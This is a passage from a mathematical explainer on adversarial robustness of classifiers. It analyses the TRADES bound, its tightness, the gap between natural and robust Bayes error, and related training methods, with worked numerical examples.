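|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.000 | 1.250 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.521 | 0.771 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.713 | 0.963 | 0.5 |

The classifier and its robust error are the same in every row, and only the bound changes. A small λ magnifies the negative products of the inner points, and the bound grows without limit as λ goes to zero. A large λ makes the outer points look unsafe even though no attack on them can succeed, and the bound approaches 1.25 as λ grows. At λ = 0.25 the bound is already uninformative, since an error can't exceed 1.

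The theorem holds for every λ, so anyone evaluating a fixed classifier can choose the λ that minimizes the bound. Here that is λ = 6, and the bound is still 50% larger than the robust error.

At λ = 1 the excess of 0.375 consists of 0.25 from the natural term and 0.125 from replacing the indicator. Dropping the condition adds nothing, because f classifies every point correctly. Reversing the labels of the two inner points turns them from boundary errors into natural errors and leaves the robust error at 0.5. The clean hinge loss at each rises to 1.5, so the natural term becomes 0.75. The penalty doesn't depend on the labels and stays at 0.625, for a total of 1.375. Dropping the condition now adds 0.5 to the excess, because both terms count the inner points.

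The exponential loss gives a looser bound even with the original labels. Its clean risk is 0.328, which ψ⁻¹ turns into 0.741, and its penalty at λ = 1 is 0.643, so the bound is 1.384. Using Frank's result for deterministic labels instead of ψ⁻¹ would lower it to 0.971.

### The bound depends on scores, not only on labels

Doubling every score gives f(x) = 2x, which labels every input as before. The inner points now have a margin of 1, so the natural term is 0. The smallest products are −1 and 24. At λ = 24 the penalty is ½·(1 + 1/24), so the bound is 0.521, while the robust error is still 0.5. Rescaling has removed most of the slack without making the classifier more robust.

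This matters for comparisons with standard adversarial training, whose objective, the adversarial surrogate risk, is also an upper bound on robust error. Zhang and colleagues write that it might not be tight in complex problems. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 37 Robustness and Accuracy Trade Off*, goes further and calls the TRADES bound the tighter of the two. In the example, that depends on the scores:

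| Score function | Adversarial hinge risk | TRADES bound at λ = 1 | TRADES bound at the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.771 |
| f(x) = 2x | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.521 |

Neither bound is always tighter. The adversarial risk is lower at every λ for f(x) = x, but the TRADES bound can be about half the adversarial risk for f(x) = 2x. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* also presents its bound as tighter than the TRADES bound, but it makes the comparison with a term that maximises the loss against the true label, not with the penalty in Theorem 3.1.

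Some of the slack arises because convex losses keep rising as the product becomes more negative. Frank's example, the ρ-margin loss min{1, max{1 − α/ρ, 0}}, never exceeds 1. With ρ = 0.5 and f(x) = x, the bound is exactly 0.5 for every λ up to 12. But this loss is flat for negative arguments, so it provides no gradient for the inputs that most need to change.

### The matching lower bound

Zhang and colleagues support their claim of tightness with Theorem 3.2. Write P for the penalty. Suppose that there are at least two possible inputs and that φ is calibrated, never negative and tends to 0 as its argument goes to infinity. Then for any θ between 0 and 1 and any tolerance ξ > 0, there exist a distribution, a score function f and a λ > 0 such that R_rob(f) − R*_nat = θ and

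ψ(θ − P) ≤ R_φ(f) − R*_φ ≤ ψ(θ − P) + ξ.

The left inequality is Theorem 3.1 rearranged. The right one is new and means that the upper bound is almost an equality in this case.

The proof adapts a construction from Bartlett and colleagues. (The printed version uses ε both for the attack radius and for the tolerance, which is ξ here.) It goes as follows:

- Since ψ is the largest convex function below ψ̃, there are numbers γ, α₁ and α₂ between 0 and 1 with γα₁ + (1 − γ)α₂ = θ and γψ̃(α₁) + (1 − γ)ψ̃(α₂) ≤ ψ(θ) + ξ/3.
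- Put probability γ on an input x₁ and 1 − γ on an input x₂. Let their labels be +1 with probability (1 + α₁)/2 and (1 + α₂)/2, so that +1 is never the less likely label.
- Choose f negative everywhere, with a conditional surrogate risk at each of the two inputs within ξ/3 of H⁻, the lowest value that a wrong-signed score allows. The excess surrogate risk is then at most ψ(θ) + 2ξ/3.
- Since f predicts −1 everywhere, no attack changes a prediction. The robust error equals the natural error, and its excess over R*_nat is γα₁ + (1 − γ)α₂ = θ.
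- Every product f(X)·f(X′) is positive. As λ shrinks, the products divided by λ grow without limit, φ of them goes to 0, and so does P. Because ψ is continuous, a small enough λ makes ψ(θ) at most ψ(θ − P) + ξ/3, which completes the proof.

For convex losses, ψ equals ψ̃, so an example of the bound's tightness needs only one kind of input. Take the hinge loss, let every input have label +1 with probability 0.6, and set f to −0.01 everywhere. The natural and robust errors are both 0.6 and R*_nat is 0.4, so the robust error exceeds R*_nat by 0.2. The surrogate risk is 0.6 × 1.01 + 0.4 × 0.99 = 1.002, which is 0.202 above its minimum of 0.8. At λ = 0.0001 the penalty is 0, so the bound is 0.202, just above the actual excess of 0.2.

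Two kinds of input are needed when ψ̃ isn't convex. For the rescaled loss from the counterexample above, ψ̃(0.5) = 0.4375 but ψ(0.5) = 0.375. The lower value comes from an equal mix of inputs whose two labels are equally likely and inputs whose label is certain.

### What the lower bound leaves untested

In the construction, the attacker has no effect, so the boundary error is zero, and the choice of λ makes the penalty vanish. This leaves the 2006 inequality, which the theorem shows is as tight here as in ordinary classification, meaning that no function smaller than ψ⁻¹ would work for every distribution. The theorem shows very little about the penalty. Theorem 3.1 would still be true with a penalty a hundred times as large, and the same construction would still "match" it with a smaller λ.

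A different example does test the penalty. Every label is +1, 20% of the inputs are at a point a, and the rest are at a distant point b. The function f is 1 everywhere except in a small region near a, within the attacker's reach, where it falls to −0.01. The natural error is 0 and the robust error is 0.2, all of it boundary error. With the hinge loss and λ = 1, the natural term is 0, the penalty is 1.01 at a and 0 at b, and the bound is again 0.202. The penalty can therefore be nearly exact too, and multiplying it by 0.9 would make the theorem false.

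Both examples show that some distributions and score functions nearly reach the bound, but they don't limit the gap for any other pair. Zhang's slides from December 2019 state that the reverse inequality holds for some distribution, some classifier and some λ. Chan's lecture mentions that λ has to be picked carefully, but it leaves out the other two qualifications and presents the two-sided inequality as a way to bound the excess surrogate risk. For f(x) = x on the four points, no λ makes the reverse inequality true, because the bound never falls below 0.77 and the robust error is 0.5.

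The construction also chooses λ last, after the distribution and the score function, whereas in training λ is fixed beforehand. If f is −0.01 everywhere, increasing λ from 0.0001 to 1 makes the penalty 0.9999 and raises the bound from 0.202 to about 1.2.

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues call the result "the tightest possible upper bound uniform over all probability distributions and measurable predictors". This is too strong if it means that no other valid bound is ever smaller. Applying the penalty only to correctly classified inputs gives a bound that also holds for every distribution and is never larger. On the four points with reversed inner labels, this bound is 0.75, while the original is 1.375. The defensible claim is that the original bound can't be lowered in the cases where it is nearly an equality. Frank doesn't claim that the 2025 bounds on adversarial surrogate risk are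 optimal and leaves that as an open problem.

### The check on handwritten digits

Zhang and colleagues also measured the gap between the two sides of Theorem 3.1 on MNIST, using handwritten 1s as the negative class and 3s as the positive class. With ε = 0.1 and the hinge loss, they trained a small convolutional network with a single output to minimise the sum of the clean loss and the penalty. They then evaluated both sides on the test set, using 20 steps of projected gradient descent to approximate the worst altered inputs in the penalty. They set R*_nat and R*_φ to 0 because an ordinarily trained network made no errors and had a hinge loss of zero.

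They report the robust accuracy, the clean hinge risk and the gap between the two sides. The penalty and the bound follow by arithmetic:

| λ | Robust error | Clean hinge risk | Penalty | Bound | Gap | Bound ÷ robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0057 | 0.0007 | 0.0117 | 0.0124 | 0.0067 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.0059 | 0.0004 | 0.0114 | 0.0118 | 0.0059 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.0063 | 0.0004 | 0.0127 | 0.0131 | 0.0068 | 2.1 |
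| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.0003 | 0.0121 | 0.0125 | 0.0059 | 1.9 |

The gaps between the two sides of the bound are small mainly because the robust error is small, although Zhang and colleagues take them as evidence that the bound is tight. The right side is about twice the quantity it bounds. If the same factor applied to a classifier with a robust error of 43%, the bound would be 86%.

Replacing the indicator with the hinge loss accounts for about 90% of the gap or more in every row, assuming that the attacks came close to the worst case. Theorem 3.2 doesn't cover this step. The ψ step adds the difference between the hinge risk and the natural error, and dropping the condition adds at most the natural error. These two steps together add at most the hinge risk, which is no more than a tenth of the gap in any row.

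The published figures don't show whether the excess comes from successful attacks with strongly negative products or from safe inputs whose products are below λ. They also don't support conclusions about the best λ, because MNIST has only about 2,100 test images of these two digits, so the robust errors amount to 12 to 14 images and the rows differ by one or two. The networks were also trained to make the right side small at the same λ, which favours a small gap. The score function f(x) = x, which was not trained this way, has a gap of 0.375 on the four points at λ = 1.

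## Why the bound compares robust error with natural Bayes error

The TRADES bound limits R_rob(f) − R*_nat, but a classifier's distance from the lowest possible robust error is R_rob(f) − R*_rob. The bound uses R*_nat because its proof relies on the 2006 inequality, which compares natural error with R*_nat. R*_nat is also simpler to work with because, unlike R*_rob, it doesn't depend on which inputs lie near each other.

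Both benchmarks are constants for a fixed distribution, so the same classifiers minimise the difference between robust error and either one. But the choice of benchmark affects what a given value of the bound implies.

### The bound cannot fall below the gap

Let g = R*_rob − R*_nat. This gap is the extra error that an attacker causes and that no classifier can avoid. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, make its size the first of their two "fundamental questions". Write U(f, λ) for the right side of the TRADES bound. For every score function and every λ,

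U(f, λ) ≥ R_rob(f) − R*_nat ≥ R*_rob − R*_nat = g.

The first inequality is the theorem, and the second holds because no robust error is below R*_rob. A larger network or longer training can't bring U below g. Subtracting g from both sides of the theorem gives the distance to the adversarial Bayes error:

R_rob(f) − R*_rob ≤ U(f, λ) − g.

Anyone who knew g could use this to show that a classifier is nearly optimal. In practice g is unknown, so we can only use R_rob(f) − R*_rob ≤ U(f, λ), and U is never smaller than g. If g = 0.1, the bound alone can't show that a classifier is within five percentage points of the optimum, even if the classifier is optimal.

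The striped distribution, where g = 1/2, is an extreme case. Let f be 0.01 on the negative stripes and 1 on the positive ones. This f always predicts +1, so its robust error is 1/2, the lowest possible. With the hinge loss, the natural term is ½ × 1.01 = 0.505. At λ = 0.0001 the penalty is 0, because every product f(X)·f(X′) is at least 0.0001. The bound is therefore 0.505, which is close to its lowest possible value. Without knowing g, a user learns only that the robust error of f is at most 50.5 percentage points above the optimum. The exponential loss gives a looser bound, because any score function that always predicts +1 has a surrogate risk of at least 1/2, which makes the natural term at least 0.866.

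The gap also limits how much the natural benchmark can mislead, at least before surrogate losses come in. Recall S(f), the excess natural error plus the probability of the boundary neighbourhood. Zhang, Peng and Yang proved that R_rob(f) − R*_nat lies between ½·S(f) and S(f). Let f̂ minimise S and let f* be an adversarial Bayes classifier. Then

R_rob(f̂) − R*_nat ≤ S(f̂) ≤ S(f*) ≤ 2(R_rob(f*) − R*_nat) = 2g,

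and subtracting g gives R_rob(f̂) − R*_rob ≤ g. So if the gap is one percentage point, minimising S costs at most one point of robust error.

### When the gap is zero

If a sequence of score functions f_n, with suitable values of λ, brings U to zero, then R_rob(f_n) converges to R*_nat. Since R*_nat ≤ R*_rob ≤ R_rob(f_n), R*_rob must equal R*_nat, so in this case the TRADES bound does prove convergence to the adversarial Bayes error, R*_rob. The natural error of f_n lies between R*_nat and R_rob(f_n), so it also converges to its minimum, R*_nat.

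The converse holds for the hinge, logistic and exponential losses if λ can shrink. When g = 0, an adversarial Bayes classifier has S = 0, so it is also a Bayes classifier and almost no input lies in its boundary neighbourhood. Consider a score function that has this classifier's sign at every input and a nearly optimal size for the input's label probability, but never a size below some small δ. Its excess surrogate risk is close to zero. For almost every input, the product of its score and the score of any point in its ball is at least δ². The penalty is therefore at most φ(δ²/λ), which vanishes as λ goes to zero.

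An example with noisy labels shows why λ may have to shrink. Half the inputs are uniform between −2 and −1 and have label +1 with probability 1/4. The other half are uniform between 1 and 2 and have label +1 with probability 3/4. Let ε = 0.5, so the distance of 2 between the intervals exceeds 2ε. The classifier that switches at 0 has a natural error of 1/4, and no attack changes its predictions. Both R*_nat and R*_rob are therefore 1/4, and g = 0.

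Now give every input its best score for the loss in question and extend the scores unchanged to all points within reach. The natural term is 0 and the bound consists of the penalty alone:

| λ | Hinge | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.629 | 0.860 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.378 | 0.740 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.124 | 0.547 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.049 |

For the exponential loss, the best score here has magnitude ½·ln 3 ≈ 0.55. The product of two such scores is 0.30, so the penalty at λ = 1 is e^(−0.30) = 0.74. Larger scores would lower the penalty but raise the clean loss, and ψ⁻¹ magnifies small increases in that loss. No score function brings the bound below 0.74 at λ = 1, even though the attacker cannot increase the best classifier's error. Dividing the product by a smaller λ lowers the penalty without changing the scores. If the labels were certain, the scores could grow without limit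 and bring the bound arbitrarily close to zero at any fixed λ.

### How large the gap can be

Pydi and Jog express R*_rob through optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Suppose both labels are equally common. Pair inputs of one class with inputs of the other, using each input once and allowing only pairs at most 2ε apart. As in the striped example, every classifier makes a robust error on at least one member of each pair. If m(ε) is the largest share of each class that such a pairing can cover, then R*_rob = m(ε)/2. Setting ε = 0 gives R*_nat = m(0)/2, and therefore

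g = (m(ε) − m(0))/2.

On the stripes, such a pairing covers every input, but no input has both labels, so m(ε) = 1, m(0) = 0 and g = 1/2. For two classes that are more than 2ε apart, m(ε) and m(0) are both zero.

Zhang, Peng and Yang, who also use the natural benchmark, call g the irreducible cost of adversarial perturbations and find how large it can be when the label probability η varies smoothly. If η changes at a bounded rate and the probability that η(X) is within t of 1/2 is at most a constant times √t, then g is of order ε^(3/4) in the worst case. It can be this large because η can cross 1/2 many times. At each crossing, a classifier can follow the change of label, which exposes a fraction of about ε of the inputs to attack, or ignore it and mislabel some inputs. With ε = 0.0001, the worst distribution has about 10 places where either option adds about 0.0001 to the error, for a total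 of about 0.001 (all up to constants). If η(X) is near 1/2 less often, the worst case is of order ε.

These rates are for a class of smooth distributions. Without smoothness, a tiny change in the data distribution can make the gap jump. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives a three-class example in which the lowest robust error is 2/3 for one distribution but 1/3 for every distribution in a sequence approaching it. The attacker can make all three classes look the same in the limit, but one class is slightly too far from the others for this to work in the sequence. An accurate estimate of the data distribution therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of g.

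### Whether real images have a gap

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real image data resemble the case of separated classes. They measured the distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class, in the maximum norm with pixel values between 0 and 1. The smallest distances are well above 2ε for four datasets:

| Dataset | 2ε | Smallest distance, training images | Smallest distance, test to training images |
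|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The last two rows leave out a few duplicate or very noisy training images. Including duplicates with conflicting labels wouldn't weaken the argument, because they raise R*_nat and R*_rob alike.

Yang and colleagues also prove that separation is enough for a perfect robust classifier. If the two classes are at least 2r apart, let

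f(x) = (distance from x to the negative class − distance from x to the positive class)/(2r).

At a positive input the first distance is at least 2r and the second is 0, so f is at least 1. Moving the input by less than r changes each distance by less than r and f by less than 1, so f stays positive. The same argument applies to negative inputs, with the signs reversed. For any ε below r, f therefore has no natural or robust error, and g = 0. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy in image classification is "not intrinsic".

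The proof needs the whole distributions to be separated, but the measurements cover only samples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that close images of different classes, if they exist, are too rare to appear in the test sets. In *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) reply that some cats do look like dogs and that datasets of limited size "deceptively appear to be well-separated".

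In high dimensions this objection is strong. Suppose images were pure noise, with 3,072 independent values between 0 and 1, and the label were +1 whenever the first value exceeded 1/2. The two classes touch, and at ε = 0.031 the gap is 2ε, or 6.2 percentage points. Yet among 50,000 such images, the closest pair with different labels would typically be about 0.92 apart, because at least one of the 3,072 values almost always differs by that much. By the measure in the table, these classes look far better separated than those of CIFAR-10. The example shows that a large distance between samples is weak evidence against a gap, though it doesn't show that real images have one, since they are not noise. The same problem affects *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019), which computes a minimum robust error from 2,000 training images per class.

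Other arguments concern the population directly. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, point out that people can't see typical perturbations, so a human classifier is both accurate and robust. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) argues similarly for a weaker condition, which allows a small probability that a photograph of a dog lies within ε of the typical cat photographs. Both arguments support a small gap more than a gap of exactly zero, since people make mistakes.

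In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) reach the opposite conclusion. They spread each input's probability evenly over its ball and calculate the Bayes error of the resulting distribution. Random noise can't cause more errors than the worst perturbation does, so this error is a lower limit on R*_rob if the distribution is known. Their estimate for CIFAR-10 implies that no classifier can have a certified robust accuracy above 67.49%. That limit now looks too low, because the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 75.28% under attack.

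On balance, the gap for ordinary photographs at the usual ε is probably small, but nobody has measured it.

### A zero gap does not make robustness learnable

Even if g = 0, a network may be unable to represent the robust classifier, or may need too much data to find it. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) respond directly to Yang and colleagues in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*. They prove that a network can robustly classify a separated training set if its size grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples times the input dimension. But some distributions require a network whose size grows exponentially with the dimension to achieve low robust error on new data, even when a plane separates the two classes and the perturbations are arbitrarily small. If the data lie on a surface of lower dimension, the exponent depends on that lower dimension instead.

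Having too few training examples can limit robust accuracy even for linear classifiers. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) shows that on some separated distributions, every learning method has an expected robust error of at least order d/n, for d dimensions and n examples. A standard method reaches a natural error of order 1/n on the same data. With the dimension and training-set size of CIFAR-10, and ignoring constants, these rates are about 6% and 0.002%. The difference disappears if the classes are much further apart than the attacker can move an input.

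Experiments by Yang and colleagues fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with TRADES at a penalty weight of 6 classified about 91% of training images correctly under attack, but only 48.6% of test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised test accuracy under attack to 52.3%. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of natural accuracy from adversarial training shrinks as the training set grows. They also proved that, in linear regression, adding correctly labelled perturbed examples can raise natural error even when the true function has zero natural and robust error.

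### Redefining robust error

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, blame the trade-off on the definition of robust error. Let p(·|x) be the true label probabilities at x and q(·|x) the model's. The usual robust risk, written with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far q is from p), is

E [ max over X′ in B(X, ε) of KL( p(·|X) ‖ q(·|X′) ) ].

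It compares the model's answer at the altered input with the label probabilities at the original. The self-consistent robust error, or SCORE, uses the altered input for both:

E [ max over X′ in B(X, ε) of KL( p(·|X′) ‖ q(·|X′) ) ].

SCORE is zero when q equals p everywhere, so the most accurate model is also the most robust one by definition. The usual risk has a different optimum. Suppose two equally common inputs lie within ε of each other and have label +1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6. The usual risk is lowest when the model outputs 0.75 for both, while SCORE is lowest when it outputs 0.9 and 0.6. Pang and colleagues regard the 0.75 solution as too smooth. The smoothing doesn't improve classification here, because +1 is the better prediction at both inputs.

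Minimising SCORE directly requires knowing how the true label probabilities change around each input. Pang and colleagues get around this by replacing the divergence with a distance D that satisfies the triangle inequality. SCORE then differs from the usual risk by at most a constant,

C = E [ max over X′ in B(X, ε) of D( p(·|X), p(·|X′) ) ],

which measures how much the true probabilities vary within a ball. The usual risk can thus stand in for SCORE, but only up to C. Once the usual risk falls below C, reducing it further raises the lower limit on SCORE, and Pang and colleagues offer this as an explanation for overfitting in adversarial training.

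In practice, Pang and colleagues replace the divergence in the training loss with squared error. For a small network trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10, this raised natural accuracy from 81.5% to 83.5%, while accuracy under attack barely changed, from 49.1% to 49.4%. The gain is useful, but it is weak evidence for the diagnosis because squared error also changes the gradients. Plain distances, for which the bound with C holds directly, worked less well. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a trade-off remains when data are limited.

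The change of target has drawbacks. When SCORE counts mistakes instead of comparing probabilities, the Bayes classifier has zero error on the stripes, even though an attacker can reverse every one of its predictions. These reversals don't count as errors because the correct label at the altered input has changed too. That is reasonable if the alteration really turns one thing into another, but not if the original label is the one that matters, as with a tampered stop sign. The true label probabilities at an altered image may also be undefined, because such an image may never occur in natural data.

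For their evaluation, Pang and colleagues assume that the more likely label never changes within a ball. Then no inputs lie in the Bayes classifier's boundary neighbourhood, so g = 0 and there is no conflict between natural and robust error for SCORE to remove. SCORE corrects the smoothing of probabilities and, where g is positive, replaces the robust error with a different goal.

Another way to change the target is to ignore rare perturbations. For two equally common Gaussian classes with unit variance in every direction, centred at distance 2 on either side of the origin, the natural Bayes error is 2.3%. An attacker who can move inputs by a Euclidean distance of 0.5 raises the lowest possible error to 6.7% in any number of dimensions d, so g is 4.4 percentage points. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lets the classifier fail on a fixed small share of the perturbations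 in each ball. For the best linear classifier, the gap then shrinks like 1/√d, because in high dimensions most perturbations are almost perpendicular to the line between the two centres. The classifier is still vulnerable to an attacker who searches for the rare perturbations that are not.

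## How minimising the bound can miss the adversarial Bayes classifier

Minimising an upper bound leads to the most robust classifier only if the bound and the robust error have the same minimiser. For TRADES the two minimisers can differ even before surrogate losses come in. With each surrogate term replaced by the probability it stands for, the objective is

J(f) = R_nat(f) + Pr[ X in the boundary neighbourhood ].

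J equals the earlier quantity S plus the constant R*_nat, so the same classifiers minimise both. The robust error counts an input once if f misclassifies it, if it lies in the neighbourhood, or if both are true. J counts it twice when both are true, and therefore

J(f) − R_rob(f) = Pr[ X misclassified and in the neighbourhood ].

This double count arises because the proof drops the requirement that points counted in the boundary error be correctly classified. Its size varies between classifiers, so J can rank two classifiers in the wrong order. The double count never exceeds a classifier's natural error, so J can be lower for the less robust of two classifiers only if their robust errors differ by less than the natural error of the more robust one.

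### A four-point example

The following example is a derivation from the definitions, not a published result. Suppose the only possible inputs are four points in a row, A, B, C and D. The attacker can move an input to an adjacent point but no further. The labels are certain:

| Point | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Label | + | − | + | − |

There are 16 ways to label the points. In the next table, ++−− means the classifier predicts + at A and B and − at C and D. Classifiers with the same values share a row.

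| Classifier | Natural error | Probability of neighbourhood | Robust error | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ++−− | 0.4 | 0.4 | **0.4** | 0.8 |
| ++++, −−−− | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | **0.5** |
| +++−, +−−− | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| ++−+, −+−− | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| −−−+, −+++ | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| +−+− | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −−++ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| −−+−, +−++ | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| +−−+, −++− | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
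| −+−+ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The adversarial Bayes classifier is ++−−. It misclassifies B and C, the two less likely points, and switches labels between them. Both points are already misclassified, so the attacker gains nothing from the switch and the boundary error is 0. No classifier can have a robust error below 0.4 because, as with the paired inputs on the stripes, every classifier makes a robust error on at least one of A and B and on at least one of C and D, and each of these errors adds at least 0.2.

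J counts B and C twice, so its value for ++−− is 0.8, and four other classifiers have lower values. The two constant classifiers minimise J at 0.5, but their robust error is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for ++−−.

The gap can be larger with other probabilities. If they are 0.37, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.37, the robust error of ++−− is 0.26 and its J is 0.52. The constant classifiers still have a J of 0.5, so minimising J gives almost twice the lowest possible robust error. This ratio approaches 2 as the probabilities of B and C fall towards 1/8. By the earlier result on minimising S, it cannot exceed 2 when labels are certain.

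In practice the double count is limited by how often a network misclassifies its training data. The TRADES network of Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues classifies about 91% of attacked training images correctly, so J and the robust error on those images differ by at most about 9 percentage points.

### Changing the weight does not help

Tuning the weight on the neighbourhood term does not correct the problem in the original example. Let the objective be R_nat(f) + w·Pr[X in the neighbourhood], with w ≥ 0. Its value is 0.4 + 0.4w for ++−−, 0.5 for a constant classifier and w for the Bayes classifier +−+−. The value for ++−− is lower than that for a constant classifier only if w is below 0.25, and lower than that for the Bayes classifier only if w is above 2/3, so no weight makes ++−− the minimiser.

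| Weight w | Minimiser | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | +−+− | 1 |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | +++− and +−−− | 0.7 |
| Above 0.6 | ++++ and −−−− | 0.5 |

Raising the weight makes the selected classifier more robust, but no weight selects the best one, ++−−. If β instead weights the actual boundary error, the objective equals 0.4 for ++−− at every β, and ++−− is the only minimiser whenever β exceeds 0.4. Reweighting the second term can't fix the problem in this example, because the problem is what that term counts.

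### With a surrogate loss, the outcome depends on λ

TRADES doesn't minimise J itself, and a surrogate loss can change how classifiers rank. With the hinge loss, for example, the TRADES bound is the clean hinge risk plus the penalty, because the labels are certain.

For ++−−, B and C are both misclassified, so the clean loss at each is at least 1. Their scores have opposite signs, so the penalty at each is also at least 1. The bound is therefore at least 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for every λ. Scores of 100, 0.01, −0.01 and −100 give a bound of 0.804 at λ = 1, close to this minimum.

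A classifier that always predicts + misclassifies B and D. A score of s at these points costs 1 + s in clean loss, and avoiding the penalty requires s² ≥ λ. If λ is at most 1, the best choice is a score of √λ at B and D and 1 at A and C, which gives a bound of

0.5·(1 + √λ).

At λ = 0.04 this is 0.6, so minimising the bound selects the constant prediction, as minimising J does. The order reverses at λ = 0.36, and at λ = 1 the bound is 1.0 for the constant prediction and 0.8 for ++−−. No other labelling has a bound below 0.9, so above λ = 0.36 minimising the bound leads to the adversarial Bayes classifier.

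The reversal happens because a large λ makes the penalty high for low scores, as if they were unsafe. At λ = 1, a misclassified point has a loss of at least 2 whether or not it is near the decision boundary, and ++−− misclassifies 40% of inputs, compared with 50% for the constant classifier. The result also requires very large scores at A and D. If no score may exceed 1 in size, the constant classifier again has the smaller bound at λ = 1, 1.0 against 1.3. So the surrogate can hide the flaw in J for some combinations of λ and allowed scores, but it doesn't remove it.

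### What dropping the label makes possible

Zhang and colleagues point out that the TRADES penalty doesn't use labels, so more unlabelled inputs give a better estimate of it. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues start from the same upper bound, J, and call its second term the smoothness loss. They argue that this term matters most for performance on new data, because adversarially trained networks make far more errors under attack than on clean inputs.

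They tested two ways to use unlabelled images. One minimises a differentiable version of the smoothness loss on them directly. The other trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, uses its predictions as "pseudo-labels" for the rest, and then runs standard adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 they kept the labels of 4,000 images and used up to 32,000 others without labels. Robust accuracy rose from 32.5% with the labelled images alone to 54.1%, compared with 55.5% when all the labels were available.

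The method without pseudo-labels gained 12.9 points, less than the pseudo-label method gained with the most unlabelled images. Combining the two worked best. Much of the gain therefore came from guessing the missing labels, which the smoothness loss doesn't need.

In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) applied the full TRADES loss to pseudo-labelled images. They used a classifier to select 500,000 images similar to those in CIFAR-10 from a large web collection, then added them to the CIFAR-10 training set. The resulting model had a robust accuracy of 62.5% and a natural accuracy of 89.7%, compared with 55.4% and 84.9% for the original TRADES model. Ordinary self-training on the same images gave a natural accuracy of 96.4% but a robust accuracy of 0%, so the extra data improve robustness only when combined with a robust loss.

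In an experiment on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the true labels added little once a good classifier existed. Carmon and colleagues replaced the labels on 531,000 extra images with pseudo-labels. Robust accuracy rose by 4 to 10 points compared with training on the 73,000 labelled images alone. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point.

Theory supports this in a simple case. For two Gaussian classes in d dimensions, with parameters that let an ordinary classifier be learned from a single example, Uesato and colleagues prove that one labelled example and on the order of ε²√d unlabelled ones are enough for a robust error of at most 1%. A fully supervised method needs the same order of examples, all labelled. Carmon and colleagues prove a similar result and show that careful selection of unlabelled data matters, because the method needs 1/α times as many relevant inputs when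 only a fraction α of the unlabelled inputs belongs to either class.

Raghunathan and colleagues show that unlabelled data can also reduce the loss of natural accuracy. For linear regression without noise, they prove that a robust form of self-training has no higher natural error than standard training and achieves the lowest possible robust error. The method pulls the robust model's predictions on unlabelled inputs towards those of the standard model. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, it had lower natural and robust error than ordinary adversarial training at every training-set size they tried.

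### Restoring the label

Pseudo-labels also make it possible to use unlabelled data with a penalty that depends on the label. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, by Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), derives such a penalty from a tighter bound. Let F(x) be the predicted class and p(k|x) the model's probability for class k. Let z(x) be a point in the ball around x with a different predicted class, or any point in the ball if there is none. Then, apart from exact ties,

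R_rob ≤ Pr[ F(X) ≠ Y ] + Pr[ F(X) ≠ F(z(X)) and p(Y|z(X)) < 1/2 ].

Without the condition on p(Y|z(X)), the right side would be J. The bound is valid because any input that contributes to the boundary error also contributes to the last term. For such an input, F(X) = Y and F assigns another class to some point in the ball, so F(z(X)) ≠ Y. Only the predicted class can have a probability above 1/2, so p(Y|z(X)) is at most 1/2.

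With two classes, the bound equals the robust error. If f misclassifies an input in the neighbourhood, z(X) gets the other label, which is the true one. Its probability is then above 1/2, so the input adds nothing to the last term. In the four-point example, this removes the double count at B and C, so ++−− gets its correct value of 0.4.

With more classes, some double counting remains. Suppose the model labels a photograph of a dog as a cat and an altered version as a truck. The photograph then counts once as a natural error and again in the last term, because the probability of "dog" is below 1/2 at the altered version. The bound still never exceeds J.

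The trained loss, called ARoW (anti-robust weighted regularisation), replaces each part of the bound with something differentiable:

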